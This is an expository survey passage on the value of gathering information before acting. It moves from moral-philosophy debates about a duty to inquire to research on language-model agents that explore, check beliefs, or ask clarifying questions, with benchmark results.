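Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, accepts the point about promises but denies that it applies to Claire. Swenson argues that the ideal of justice in layoffs is to lay off the person one believes to be least productive, and that laying off the latest hire only approximates it. Claire's uninformed choice is therefore regrettable in some way, even if she had no better option by then. Devon has nothing to regret, because the ideal for promises is only to keep the ones he has made. Claire's informed act is therefore worth more than her uninformed one, and she ought to inquire.

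### Degrees of belief

Lee-Stronach's *Duty and Ignorance*, a 2020 reply in *Ethics*, uses the value of information. Lee-Stronach rejects Smith's rule because it refers only to what Claire believes outright. Claire can have no outright belief about who is less productive and still have some degree of confidence in each possibility.

Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely. Laying off the right person is worth 0 and laying off the wrong one is worth −1, or very slightly more if that person is Max. If she decides now, either choice is worth about −0.5. If she first makes an inquiry that is right 99% of the time and acts on the result, the plan is worth about −0.01. She therefore ought to inquire, unless the inquiry is about half as bad as a wrongful layoff.

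Claire may have too little evidence for an exact probability, so Lee-Stronach represents her confidence in each possibility by a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Bradley and Steele picture such a range as a committee whose members each hold one exact probability. The member with the strongest view expects −0.4 from deciding now, and every member expects −0.01 after the inquiry. They all want the evidence and will almost certainly agree about what to do with it. Claire's case differs from that of the two coins, where vague beliefs made free evidence harmful.

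Lee-Stronach claims that this calculation works even if fulfilling a created duty has no positive value. But it assigns −1 when an uninformed Claire lays off the wrong person, and Smith could object that her act is worth 0 because she did everything her beliefs required. The calculation needs a theory in which the facts about Max and Mina determine how good each outcome is, while Claire's beliefs determine only how likely it is. That theory seems more natural, since the point of the duty is to treat Max and Mina justly. Still, it differs from the kind of theory Smith attacked, and Swenson's ideals are one reason to make the change.

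Smith also doubted that such theories could assign values to acts under uncertainty. If laying off the person who is certainly least productive is worth 0, it is unclear what value to give laying off someone who has a 90% chance of being least productive. In Lee-Stronach's approach, the value is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, about −0.1. Swenson's ideals assign no such value, so they cannot show how reliable an inquiry must be to be worth making. Lee-Stronach adds that a theory of duties could use a risk-averse rule instead, though risk-averse agents sometimes decline free evidence.

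### Where duty and calculation agree

Suppose an act goes wrong with probability p, the error causes a loss L, and a check with cost c would always reveal the error in time. Checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c. Ordinary judgments about when to check follow the same pattern.

| What changes | Effect on the calculation | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes rise | L is larger | A nurse checks a dose of morphine more carefully than a dose of vitamins |
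| Doubt grows | p is larger | A driver looks again after hearing a noise behind the car |
| The check gets cheaper | c is smaller | A clerk reads a phone number back to the caller |
| The act cannot be undone | L is larger, because nobody can correct the error later | Someone opens a folder before erasing it, but not before moving it |

More doubt gives more reason to check, but only up to a point. Someone who is nearly sure that an act is wrong should simply not do it.

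Askell's *The Moral Value of Information* (2017) gives a similar list for charitable giving, and notes that nobody should stop to gather information while a car is driving towards them. It also shows that a check is worth more if the agent will use the answer many times. Suppose a doctor's established drugs add five years of life on average, and a new one adds either two or ten, with equal chances. Without a trial, the doctor prescribes the new drug and expects it to add six years per patient. A trial that settled the question would raise this to 7.5, because half the time the doctor would switch back and gain three years per patient. If the trial costs $5,000 and a treatment $100, the same money could treat 50 patients and add 300 years of life, so the trial is worthwhile if its result will guide the treatment of more than 200 patients. (Askell gives the figure as 2,000.) This fits the common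 view that a hospital has a stronger duty to find out than a doctor with one patient.

The inconvenience of an answer is also a poor reason for not looking, both morally and in the formal models. In one of Swenson's cases, Daisy's daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy researches clinics, she will find that the best one is far away, and she will have to break a promise to give a lecture. If she doesn't, she can use the local clinic and keep her promise. Swenson thinks she ought to do the research, and the calculation gives the same result if better care for the child is worth more than the lecture.

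### Waiting before an irreversible act

Sometimes the only way to check is to wait until more is known. Smith accepts that one often can and should postpone a moral decision for this reason. The formal argument comes from economics, where Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to approve a development that destroys something irreplaceable.

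Heyes and Kapur (2023) explain the idea with a simple model in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*. Suppose clearing a forest would yield 10 this year and 40 later. The intact forest is worth either 100, perhaps because of its species, or nothing, and its owner will find out which next year. If there is a 30% chance that it is worth 100, clearing it now yields 50 and destroys an expected value of 30, for an expected net gain of 20. An owner who had to decide now or never should therefore clear it.

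An owner who can wait loses only this year's 10 by doing so. Next year, they will clear the forest if it is worthless, gaining 40, and keep it otherwise. The probability that it is worthless is 0.7, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28. This owner should clear the forest at once only if the chance that it is valuable is below 10/(100 − 40), or about 17%, while an owner who must decide now or never should clear it at any chance below 50%.

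*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two ways economists measure the extra value of waiting. The first is how much better waiting is than clearing the forest now, which is 8. The second is the value of the information itself, which is 18 because waiting without learning anything would be worth only 10. This second measure is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves that it is never negative, using the same step as Good's theorem and without assuming risk aversion.

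People who can undo an act can often do it first and correct it later. One of Traeger's examples helps to show why it matters that the act is irreversible. A project costs 1 and will be worth either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so starting now is worth 1 on average. Waiting lets the investor avoid the failure and is worth 1.5β, where β is the discount factor for the delay, so waiting is better if β is above 2/3. But if the investor could recover the full cost after a failure, starting now would be worth 1 + 0.5β, which is more than 1.5β whenever β is below 1.

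Waiting has limits as a form of checking. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that it gains nothing if time will not resolve the doubt, and that it can do permanent harm. Postponing measures against global warming may save money if they prove unnecessary, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible. Heyes and Kapur add that an organisation can carry out only so many projects at once, so postponed projects compete with new ones and some never happen. The forest decision is also all-or-nothing. When people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning does not always favor committing less, though Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the real exceptions are special cases and probably rare.

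### The overconfident agent

The calculations so far use the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Suppose an error would reduce utility by 1,000,000 and a check would reduce it by 10. An agent that puts the chance of error at one in a million expects to lose 1 by not checking, so it doesn't check. If the true chance is one in a hundred, checking would prevent an average loss of 10,000. Most people would think that the agent ought to have checked, and that its confidence made the failure worse, if anything.

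The usual reply is that the agent should use the probability its evidence supports, however confident it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes what a person ought to do given their beliefs from what they ought to do given their evidence. If the evidence supports a rate of one in a hundred, calculating with that rate gives the right verdict. This defends the formula but does little to help the agent, because overconfident people usually think their evidence supports their confidence.

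The agent can do better by allowing that it may have misjudged. Suppose it assigns probability q to being in the kind of situation where it errs one time in a hundred. Not checking then has an expected loss of about 1 + 10,000q, which exceeds the loss of 10 from checking once q is above roughly one in a thousand. Even a slight doubt about its calibration (the match between how confident it is and how often it is right) therefore makes the check worthwhile. In Neth's examples, the agent had reason to avoid evidence because it doubted its later reasoning, not its present reasoning.

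An agent with no such doubt needs a fixed rule that applies however confident it feels, such as always looking before reversing. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes how to make the right choice on one occasion from which procedure to adopt for many. Over 1,000 acts like this one, always checking costs 10,000. Never checking costs about 1,000 if the agent is right about its error rate, but about 10 million if the true rate is one in a hundred. Always checking is better whenever the true rate is above one in 100,000.

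An agent could rarely establish from its own record that it errs less than once in 100,000 acts, because it would need about 300,000 acts in a row without an error to be 95% confident. Extreme confidence sometimes has better grounds, as when someone knows how many tickets a lottery has sold. Most human judgments lack such grounds, and so do most judgments by language-model agents. Researchers have since tested these agents for acting without confirming.

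The weakness of this reply is that an agent sure of its own calibration has no reason to adopt the rule, so someone else usually has to impose it, such as an employer who has seen the error records. The rule also needs set conditions for when it applies, or it becomes the unhelpful duty to question everything. It works best for acts the agent can recognise without judging its own doubt, such as permanent deletions or payments above a fixed sum. As with the malaria tests, it works only if the agent acts on the result.

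### Costs and risks that fall on different people

The calculation adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears them. Suppose a check would cost each of a million customers 0.02, or 20,000 in total, and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of an error that costs one person 1,000,000. The expected saving is 10,000, so by this calculation the check is not worth making. Many people would object that saving each customer 0.02 cannot justify exposing someone to ruin.

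The strength of this objection depends on who is at risk. If the victim is equally likely to be any of the customers, each faces an expected loss of 0.01 without the check and pays 0.02 with it. A customer who values each unit of money equally would rather go without the check, so adding up gives the result that each of them wants. If the victim would be a bystander who gains nothing from the business, this defence does not apply. A principle by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, fits this difference. Under it, a risk to a person is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

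Defenders of the calculation can also change the weights. In expected utility theory, an outcome's utility can represent the strength of the moral reasons for it, so harm to a bystander can count for more than the same harm to a customer, and the agent's own convenience can count for less. The calculation can include harm done by the inquiry itself. Lee-Stronach considers a version of the layoff case in which Claire can learn about Max and Mina only by violating their privacy. The information is worth 0.49, so she should not inquire if the violation is more than about half as bad as a wrongful layoff.

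The main alternative to adding up is a limit on risk, such as a duty to check whenever the chance of killing someone is above 0.1%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed that such limits have odd consequences. In an example adapted from theirs, a crew is about to demolish two buildings, each with a 0.08% chance that someone is inside. Each demolition alone is below the limit, but if one switch destroys both buildings, the chance of killing someone is about 0.16% and the crew has to check. The number of switches should not matter. Applying the limit to each person at risk avoids this problem but creates another, because the crew could then expose 5,000 people to a risk of 0.08% each without checking, and four of them would die on average.

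### Checks that could not change the act

A university has conclusive proof that a student cheated and will expel the student whatever happens at a hearing. The value of information from the hearing is therefore zero. Most people still think the student has a right to a hearing.

One reply is that the university is probably wrong to be certain. If a wrongful expulsion is 1,000 times as bad as the time spent on a hearing, the hearing is worth holding if it has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing one.

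A defender of expected utility theory can also reply that a hearing does more than provide information, since it lets the student answer the charge and shows other students that the process is fair. An outcome in the theory can include how the agent acted, so these benefits can have a value of their own. The value of information is then correctly zero, and these benefits are the reason for the hearing.

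This second reply can accommodate almost any duty, which makes it less informative. Swenson reasons similarly when he treats the intuition that someone has a duty to inquire as evidence that the values should be set to produce that duty. A calculation with values chosen this way cannot show that the intuition is mistaken, or help someone who doesn't know whether to check.

In other cases, ordinary moral standards also count it as wrong to make a check that cannot change anything, such as a painful medical test that would not affect the treatment. The student's hearing is different because it is for the student's benefit as well as the university's, and a student who did not want one could decline it.

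## Language-model agents that probe their surroundings before acting, from 2024

A language-model agent is a language model whose output includes commands to tools, such as a web browser or a program that opens files. An agent asked to fix a faulty program can read the files before it changes anything. Reading a file is an information-gathering action, like listening for the tiger. The agent can also ask the person who gave it the task a question, but that takes up the person's time as well.

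### A text record instead of a belief

A language-model agent keeps a transcript of its actions and tool outputs rather than the belief state a POMDP planner would keep, and the model reads this transcript before each action. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the transcript contains enough information to work out the correct belief, but no part of the agent does the calculation. The model has to infer the probabilities from the text at every step, and it may do so badly.

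Two transcripts that justify the same belief can lead to different actions. For example, the model may respond differently to a record of sounds from the left, the right and the left again than to a record of one sound from the left. Long tasks make this worse, because the agent has to cut or summarise a transcript that exceeds the model's input limit.

A language-model agent does not compute the value of gathering information. In the tiger problem, a planner listens because the Bellman equation gives listening a higher value than opening a door, whereas a language model writes "listen" if its training makes that text likely at that point. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) note in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that agents often investigate by fixed habit. The coding agent SWE-agent, for example, starts by reading through the existing code.

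### Bandit tests

The bandit problem is a simple way to test whether a model explores without an explicit belief. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, on a game with five buttons. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. In each round, the prompt described the game and listed every earlier press and its result, and the model chose the next button. Games usually lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers tried 32 versions of the prompt.

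Total reward was a poor measure over so few rounds. On a scale where 1 means always pressing the best button and 0 means never pressing it, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for Thompson sampling. Yet in half of its runs, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. A longer game would only increase the loss, as it would for a greedy learner stuck on a worse button.

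The table gives the rate of this failure and a measure of the opposite fault, pressing all the buttons about equally often. That measure is five times the least-used button's share of presses, so 1 means perfectly even. The figures come from 1,000 runs for each algorithm and ten for each GPT-4 prompt.

| Player | Runs without the best button in the last 50 rounds | Evenness of presses |
|---|---|---|
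| UCB, an optimistic algorithm | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, asked for a probability for each button | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, with a hint, a summary and step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as the greedy algorithm did. In a 500-round game, it did so in more than 60% of runs. When it gave probabilities instead of choosing a button, it kept pressing bad buttons until the end.

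Only the last design in the table avoided both faults. Its prompt hinted that the model should balance exploring against using the best button, and replaced the list of past presses with each button's count and average reward. Those counts and averages are the belief state of a bandit problem, so GPT-4 explored well only when a separate program had computed that state. In a longer test with 40 runs, it abandoned the best button in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that harder problems may not allow such a summary, for example if the agent can try each option only a few times.

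Later tests found similar faults. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 explored efficiently when the prompt told it to, but without that instruction models often settled early on a worse option. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models on a game described only in words. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time, compared with 38% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Phi-2. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but Qwen3-8B kept trying to write it out, so the format may account for some of its poor result.

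*When Greedy Wins* (2025) tested models trained on bandit problems. Training lowered their regret, but the trained models permanently abandoned the best option more often than the untrained model did. In each game, they chose it either almost always or almost never. Rewarding a model for its score can therefore teach it to commit early, as a greedy learner does. These tests cover small models and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

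### Making agents look more

One remedy is to tell the model to investigate. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built a method called InfoSeeker that uses three prompts in turn:

1. The first asks the model for actions that would test its assumptions, and the agent carries them out.
2. The second asks the model to summarise what those actions revealed.
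3. The third asks for a plan, which the agent then follows.

The cycle repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps.

Fang and Ke tested this in small text simulations, some of which break an assumption the model would naturally make. For example, a robot arm stops a fixed distance from where the agent sends it, so the agent has to move it to a few points and measure the error. The table shows the success rates within 100 steps of InfoSeeker and the best of four other methods, for two underlying models.

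| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best other method | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other method | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that misses by a fixed distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot with reversed controls | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint tubes with wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| One stack of blocks, some out of sight | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Several stacks of blocks, some out of sight | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

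Fang and Ke's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot-arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was 10 points, and GPT-4o did much worse with InfoSeeker when it had to build several stacks. Most of the gains are still large, and a warning alone doesn't produce them. When the researchers gave the other methods a warning that things might not work as expected, the best of them reached 28% on the single stack of blocks, compared with InfoSeeker's 62%.

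An agent can also explore before it has a task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let an agent take up to 100 steps in an unfamiliar world and tell it to learn what it can. The agent then writes a summary, which goes into its prompt when it gets a task. The agent can't calculate the value of information without a task, so the researchers measure coverage, the share of facts on a prepared list that it discovers. The list includes places, important objects and what the agent can do with them.

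The study used three text worlds, which involve household chores, science experiments and crafting objects from raw materials. In the test below, different models explored, but a small model, Qwen3-4B, always did the tasks.

| Model that explored | Average steps | Coverage | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
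| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Summaries from the weak explorers lowered the success rate. Like Wu and Rus's diagnostic agent, Qwen3-4B must have misread or misused the extra evidence. Exploration limited to ten steps also lowered the success rate, even when the explorer had been trained to explore.

Training on tasks reduced how much of the world Qwen3-4B explored. Ye and colleagues therefore added training rounds that rewarded the model for covering more of the world, one for every five task rounds. This raised its average success from 73.9% to 77.2% when it went straight to the task, and to 79.5% when it explored first. The training thus accounts for more of the gain than exploring first does. In failed attempts, the share of actions that repeated an earlier one fell from 63% to 25%.

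The coverage reward is a kind of curiosity reward. It counts each fact on the list only once, so the agent can't keep earning reward by observing a source of noise, but someone has to supply the list.

### Choosing which belief to check

A belief that was correct when the agent formed it can go out of date while the agent works. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, have the agent keep a list of such beliefs, for example that a tool is available or a door is open. Before each action, their method EnvProbe scores every belief by adding up four numbers:

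- how much the belief matters to the task
- how closely the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last checked it
- how unsure the model says it is

If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it uses one step to look up the true value and then plans again.

With GPT-4o mini as the model, EnvProbe ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct in a world of tools that depend on one another, compared with 31.3% for an agent that checked at regular intervals. In two worlds where objects move and routes change, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. However, an agent that never checked anything scored 38.7% in those two worlds, so it is unclear whether checking helped there. The 38.7% comes from a separate comparison that may not use the same runs.

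The model's statements of doubt were a poor guide to what it should check, because a model that is confidently wrong reports no doubt. When Song and Cai removed these statements from the score, correct beliefs in the tool world rose to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2% because every check uses up a step.

Song and Cai derive a limit from this trade-off. If a task needs K useful actions and each action is useful with probability at most η, the chance of success cannot exceed η times the average number of steps left for acting, divided by K. With 20 steps, K = 12 and η = 0.6, eight checks lower the limit from 100% to 60%. Checks can make up for the steps they use only by making the remaining actions more likely to be useful.

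### Supplying probabilities and prices

Ding and colleagues tell the model how likely each possibility is and how much each look reduces the reward, then let it decide when to stop looking. In their tests, each look multiplies the final reward by a discount γ, so with γ = 0.8, a correct answer after two looks earns 0.64.

Their simplest test adapts Weitzman's boxes. One of three boxes holds a prize of 1, and the agent can open boxes to check them or commit to one. Each check discounts the prize by a factor of γ. Their rule is to commit when the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. This is exactly right for two boxes, because one check reveals where the prize is. With three, it can lead to too much checking. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and γ is 0.62. Under the rule, the agent checks the most likely box. If that box is empty, the other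 two are equally likely and a second check is the best choice. Checking therefore has an expected value of 0.62 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.62) = 0.53, while committing at once has an expected value of 0.6.

Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 94% of games when its prompt stated the probabilities, and in 23% when it did not. The 23% was bound to be low, because the rule cannot be applied without the probabilities. When the model had the probabilities but its reasoning mode was off, it followed the rule in only 20% of games, which is a better sign that it needs to reason.

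Real tasks don't come with known probabilities, so Ding and colleagues had to estimate them. In one test, the model answered 1,000 factual questions from memory or after looking up a passage. Looking up is worthwhile if γ times the chance of being right afterwards is at least the chance of being right from memory. On average, the model had a 58% chance of being right after a lookup and a 23% chance from memory, so a lookup is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.39. The model's stated confidence was too inaccurate to use in this comparison, differing from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 3 points. With the corrected figures in its prompt, the model looked things up more often when the penalty for doing so was small and less often when it was large, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

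In another experiment, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it worked. After training on rewards alone, it always tested first, however large the penalty for testing. When the same training also gave it probabilities estimated from the file's name, it sometimes ran the code first, mostly when the penalty for doing so was small. Its reward was 0.268 with these probabilities and 0.259 without them.

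Chattopadhayay and Halder go further by withholding the transcript, giving GPT-4o only the exact belief and telling it to choose greedily. In their tiger games, this raised the share in which the model opened the right door from 80% to 95%, but a second batch with the same settings reached only 84%. In the first batch, the model listened 1.45 times on average after a free first sound, close to the 1.7 of a player who always listens until one door is two sounds ahead of the other.

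The gain disappeared in a larger test, a simulated attack on six computers, each of which might be vulnerable. Scans gave wrong results 10% to 15% of the time. GPT-4o averaged −5.4 points without a belief, −2.8 with the exact belief and 7.9 with a belief that it kept in its own words. Each average comes from 40 games, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes a comparison with six other methods, but the researchers could afford to run only two of them.

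### When each method stops, and what it costs

| Method | What ends the looking | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSeeker | The model's own choice, or the limit of 100 steps for the whole task | Looks use up part of the 100 steps |
| Exploring before the task | The model's own choice, or a fixed budget | 36 to 86 steps for the two models whose exploration helped |
| EnvProbe | A threshold and a number of checks, both set in advance | One step per check |
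| Calibrate-Then-Act | A comparison of the chance of being right with the cost of a look | Lookups on 65% of questions instead of 61%, but slightly fewer tests of files |
| Exact belief beside the model | A comparison of immediate rewards | 1.45 more listens, and 1,270 tokens (pieces of text) per tiger game instead of 459 |

InfoSeeker and the exploration phase make the agent look more but give it no way to determine when another look isn't worth its cost. EnvProbe limits the number of looks, but it doesn't derive its threshold or budget from the value of the task. Calibrate-Then-Act is the only one that weighs each look against its cost, so it can make an agent look less. With the exact belief, the agent can determine when it is sure enough to open a door, but only by a greedy rule.

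Extra exploration can still save steps. In a block-stacking task with some blocks out of sight, InfoSeeker succeeded 72% of the time after 135 steps, while a planner that never investigated succeeded 42% of the time after 310. Claude Opus 4.5's exploration is harder to justify for a single task, since it took 86 steps and gained 8.6 points. It could be worthwhile if one summary served many tasks in the same place.

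### How close the tests are to real work

Most of these environments are small simulations in which a few commands reveal everything that matters. The designers often hid a fact the agent needed, so agents that investigate before acting have an advantage they might not have elsewhere. In EnvProbe's environments, checks always return accurate information and do no damage. In real work, a log may be out of date, and running an unfamiliar script to see what it does may delete something.

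The gains were smaller in tests closer to ordinary tasks. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips to suit a user's wishes, InfoSeeker succeeded 6.11% of the time and the best other method 5.56%, a difference of one task in 180. On an existing benchmark for packing objects with a robot arm, InfoSeeker did better than the best other method in two of six settings, worse in two and the same in two. On the factual questions in Ding and colleagues' test, which are also realistic, the reward rose by 0.01.

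A deployed agent is not given the resources an observation will use or the probability of each hidden fact, so a rule like Calibrate-Then-Act's would have to rely on estimates. When Ding and colleagues made their file-format predictor less accurate, the benefit of its predictions shrank gradually, and even noisy predictions helped.

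## Language-model agents that ask or confirm before acting, from 2025

The agents in the previous section learned by probing their surroundings, but often only the user knows the missing fact. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah, how much or why. The agent can guess the details and pay, ask the manager, run a check such as looking up how many employees are called Sarah, or decline and leave the task to a person. Guessing risks paying the wrong person, and asking takes up the manager's time. A check can find only what the records contain, and declining leaves the work undone.

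Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian match the agent's response to what is missing. If the request lacks a detail that the tool requires, the agent should ask for it by name. If the agent can't tell whether something is true, such as whether its last payment went through, it should run one check and hand over to a person if the check doesn't settle the question. If the action would commit the user to something they haven't clearly approved, the agent should state the consequences and wait for approval.

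Some researchers argue that training and testing push agents towards guessing, which they call compliance bias. On many benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it. An agent that stops to verify may run out of steps and score nothing.

### Working out whether a question is worth asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate what a question is worth before asking it. At each turn, their method goes through these steps:

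1. Have the model give a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. Find the act with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. Have the model write a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, have the model predict how a user with each possible aim would reply, revise the probabilities for each reply, and find the best act again.
5. Average those results over the possible replies, then subtract the value of acting now and a fixed cost for the user's attention.
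6. Ask the question with the highest remaining value if it is above zero, and otherwise act.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to London, and the agent finds a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive direct one. From past bookings, the model estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wants the cheap flight. Booking the right flight has a utility of 1, booking the wrong one has a utility of 0, and each question subtracts 0.05. Booking the cheap flight now has an expected utility of 0.7. If the agent asks whether the user minds a stop, it will book the right flight whatever the reply, so asking raises expected utility by 0.3, or by 0.25 after subtracting 0.05 for the question. Asking about a window seat has no value if both flights have one.

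If the model were 97% sure, the question about the stop would be worth only 0.03 and the agent would book without asking. But if the right flight were worth 10, the same question would be worth 0.3 and the agent should ask. An agent that asks until the model reaches a set level of confidence would treat both cases the same.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, with a reward of 1 for naming the right animal out of 100, and on medical cases, with a reward of 10 for choosing the right diagnosis out of 15. In one medical case, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence gave the wrong diagnosis after nine questions, when the estimated value of another question was still 0.70. With the value-of-information rule, the agent asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis.

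The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The figures appear to be totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Rule | Questions asked | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if a question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask whenever the model sees fit | 184 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 91 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always ask 10 | 110 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
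| Always ask 20 (10 for a diagnosis) | 210 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 126 or 123 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

When the penalty per question was low, always asking 20 questions scored slightly higher than the value-of-information rule. The value-of-information rule scored highest when the penalty was high, although raising the penalty fivefold reduced the number of questions it asked only from 126 to 123. Dong and colleagues report that, across all tests, their rule matched or beat the best competing rule in 18 of 20 conditions, although they tuned only the competing rules.

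The two exceptions were both with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the highest question costs. At 0.20 per question, the rule lost 0.96, while never asking would have lost nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities would not expect such a loss, because it would ask only when a question was worth more than its cost. The model therefore probably overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. They chose the cost of a question themselves and did not measure how much real users mind being interrupted.

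### When the user can correct the result

Dong and colleagues assume that the task ends when the agent acts. But often the user can look at the result and ask for a change, so acting also produces information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that accounts for this by comparing the value of asking a question before acting with the value of acting now and possibly receiving a correction.

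A simplified calculation compares asking first with acting first. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, c the loss from asking a question, k the loss from making a correction, and D the damage that a wrong act does before the user corrects it. If a question or a correction always settles the matter, the average loss is c for asking first and p(k + D) for acting first, so asking first is better when c < p(k + D).

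In the flight example, p is 0.3. Suppose a question and a correction each carry a loss of 0.05. If the agent only drafts the booking, a wrong draft does no damage, so acting first has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, less than the 0.05 for asking. If the agent buys the ticket and changing it has a fee worth 0.5, the expected loss from acting first is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, so the agent should ask. If the ticket cannot be changed, a correction repairs nothing and D is the whole loss. Asking is therefore most valuable before irreversible acts and often pointless before acts that are easy to correct.

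Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant that answered ambiguous questions for a user simulated by another language model. In one version the assistant's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for every other method. Wrong answers did no harm in this test, so it supports acting first when mistakes are harmless. The case for asking before a damaging act rests on the calculation.

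In a second experiment, an agent prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and could not change a meal once it was finished. When the model had examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it did about as well as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions.

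When GPT-5.4-mini was allowed to reason for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions and its answers improved little. But REVOIR, like Dong and colleagues' rule, looks only one question ahead, so it has the same weakness as the one-step agent in the tiger problem.

### How late a question still helps

In a long task, the value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it to the agent at a fixed point during the task. The agents could not ask for it, so the results show the value of an answer separately from how well an agent asks.

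The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks took 6 to 20 actions. The missing information was either the goal (what the agent should produce) or the input (which data it should use).

| Task and missing information | Known from the start | Given at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
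| Tool use, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through helped almost as much as learning it at the start, but these tasks are so short that 10% is the first or second action. By 30%, most of the benefit was gone. The benefit of information about the input declined more slowly and disappeared after about the halfway point.

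Gulati and colleagues explain this by how much of the finished work depends on the missing fact. An answer is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of that work that doesn't depend on it. Nearly every action depends on the goal, but only some depend on a particular data source.

They also state in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures only partly support this. In the tool-use tasks, agents did slightly worse with late information about the input than with none, and about the same with late information about the goal. In code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through helped, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Each row of the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

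Gulati and colleagues also recorded when models ask questions on their own, in 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are late for a question about the goal. But the agents usually failed the office tasks even with full information, and timing had no clear effect, so these sessions do not show that asking late did harm.

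### Training agents to ask useful questions

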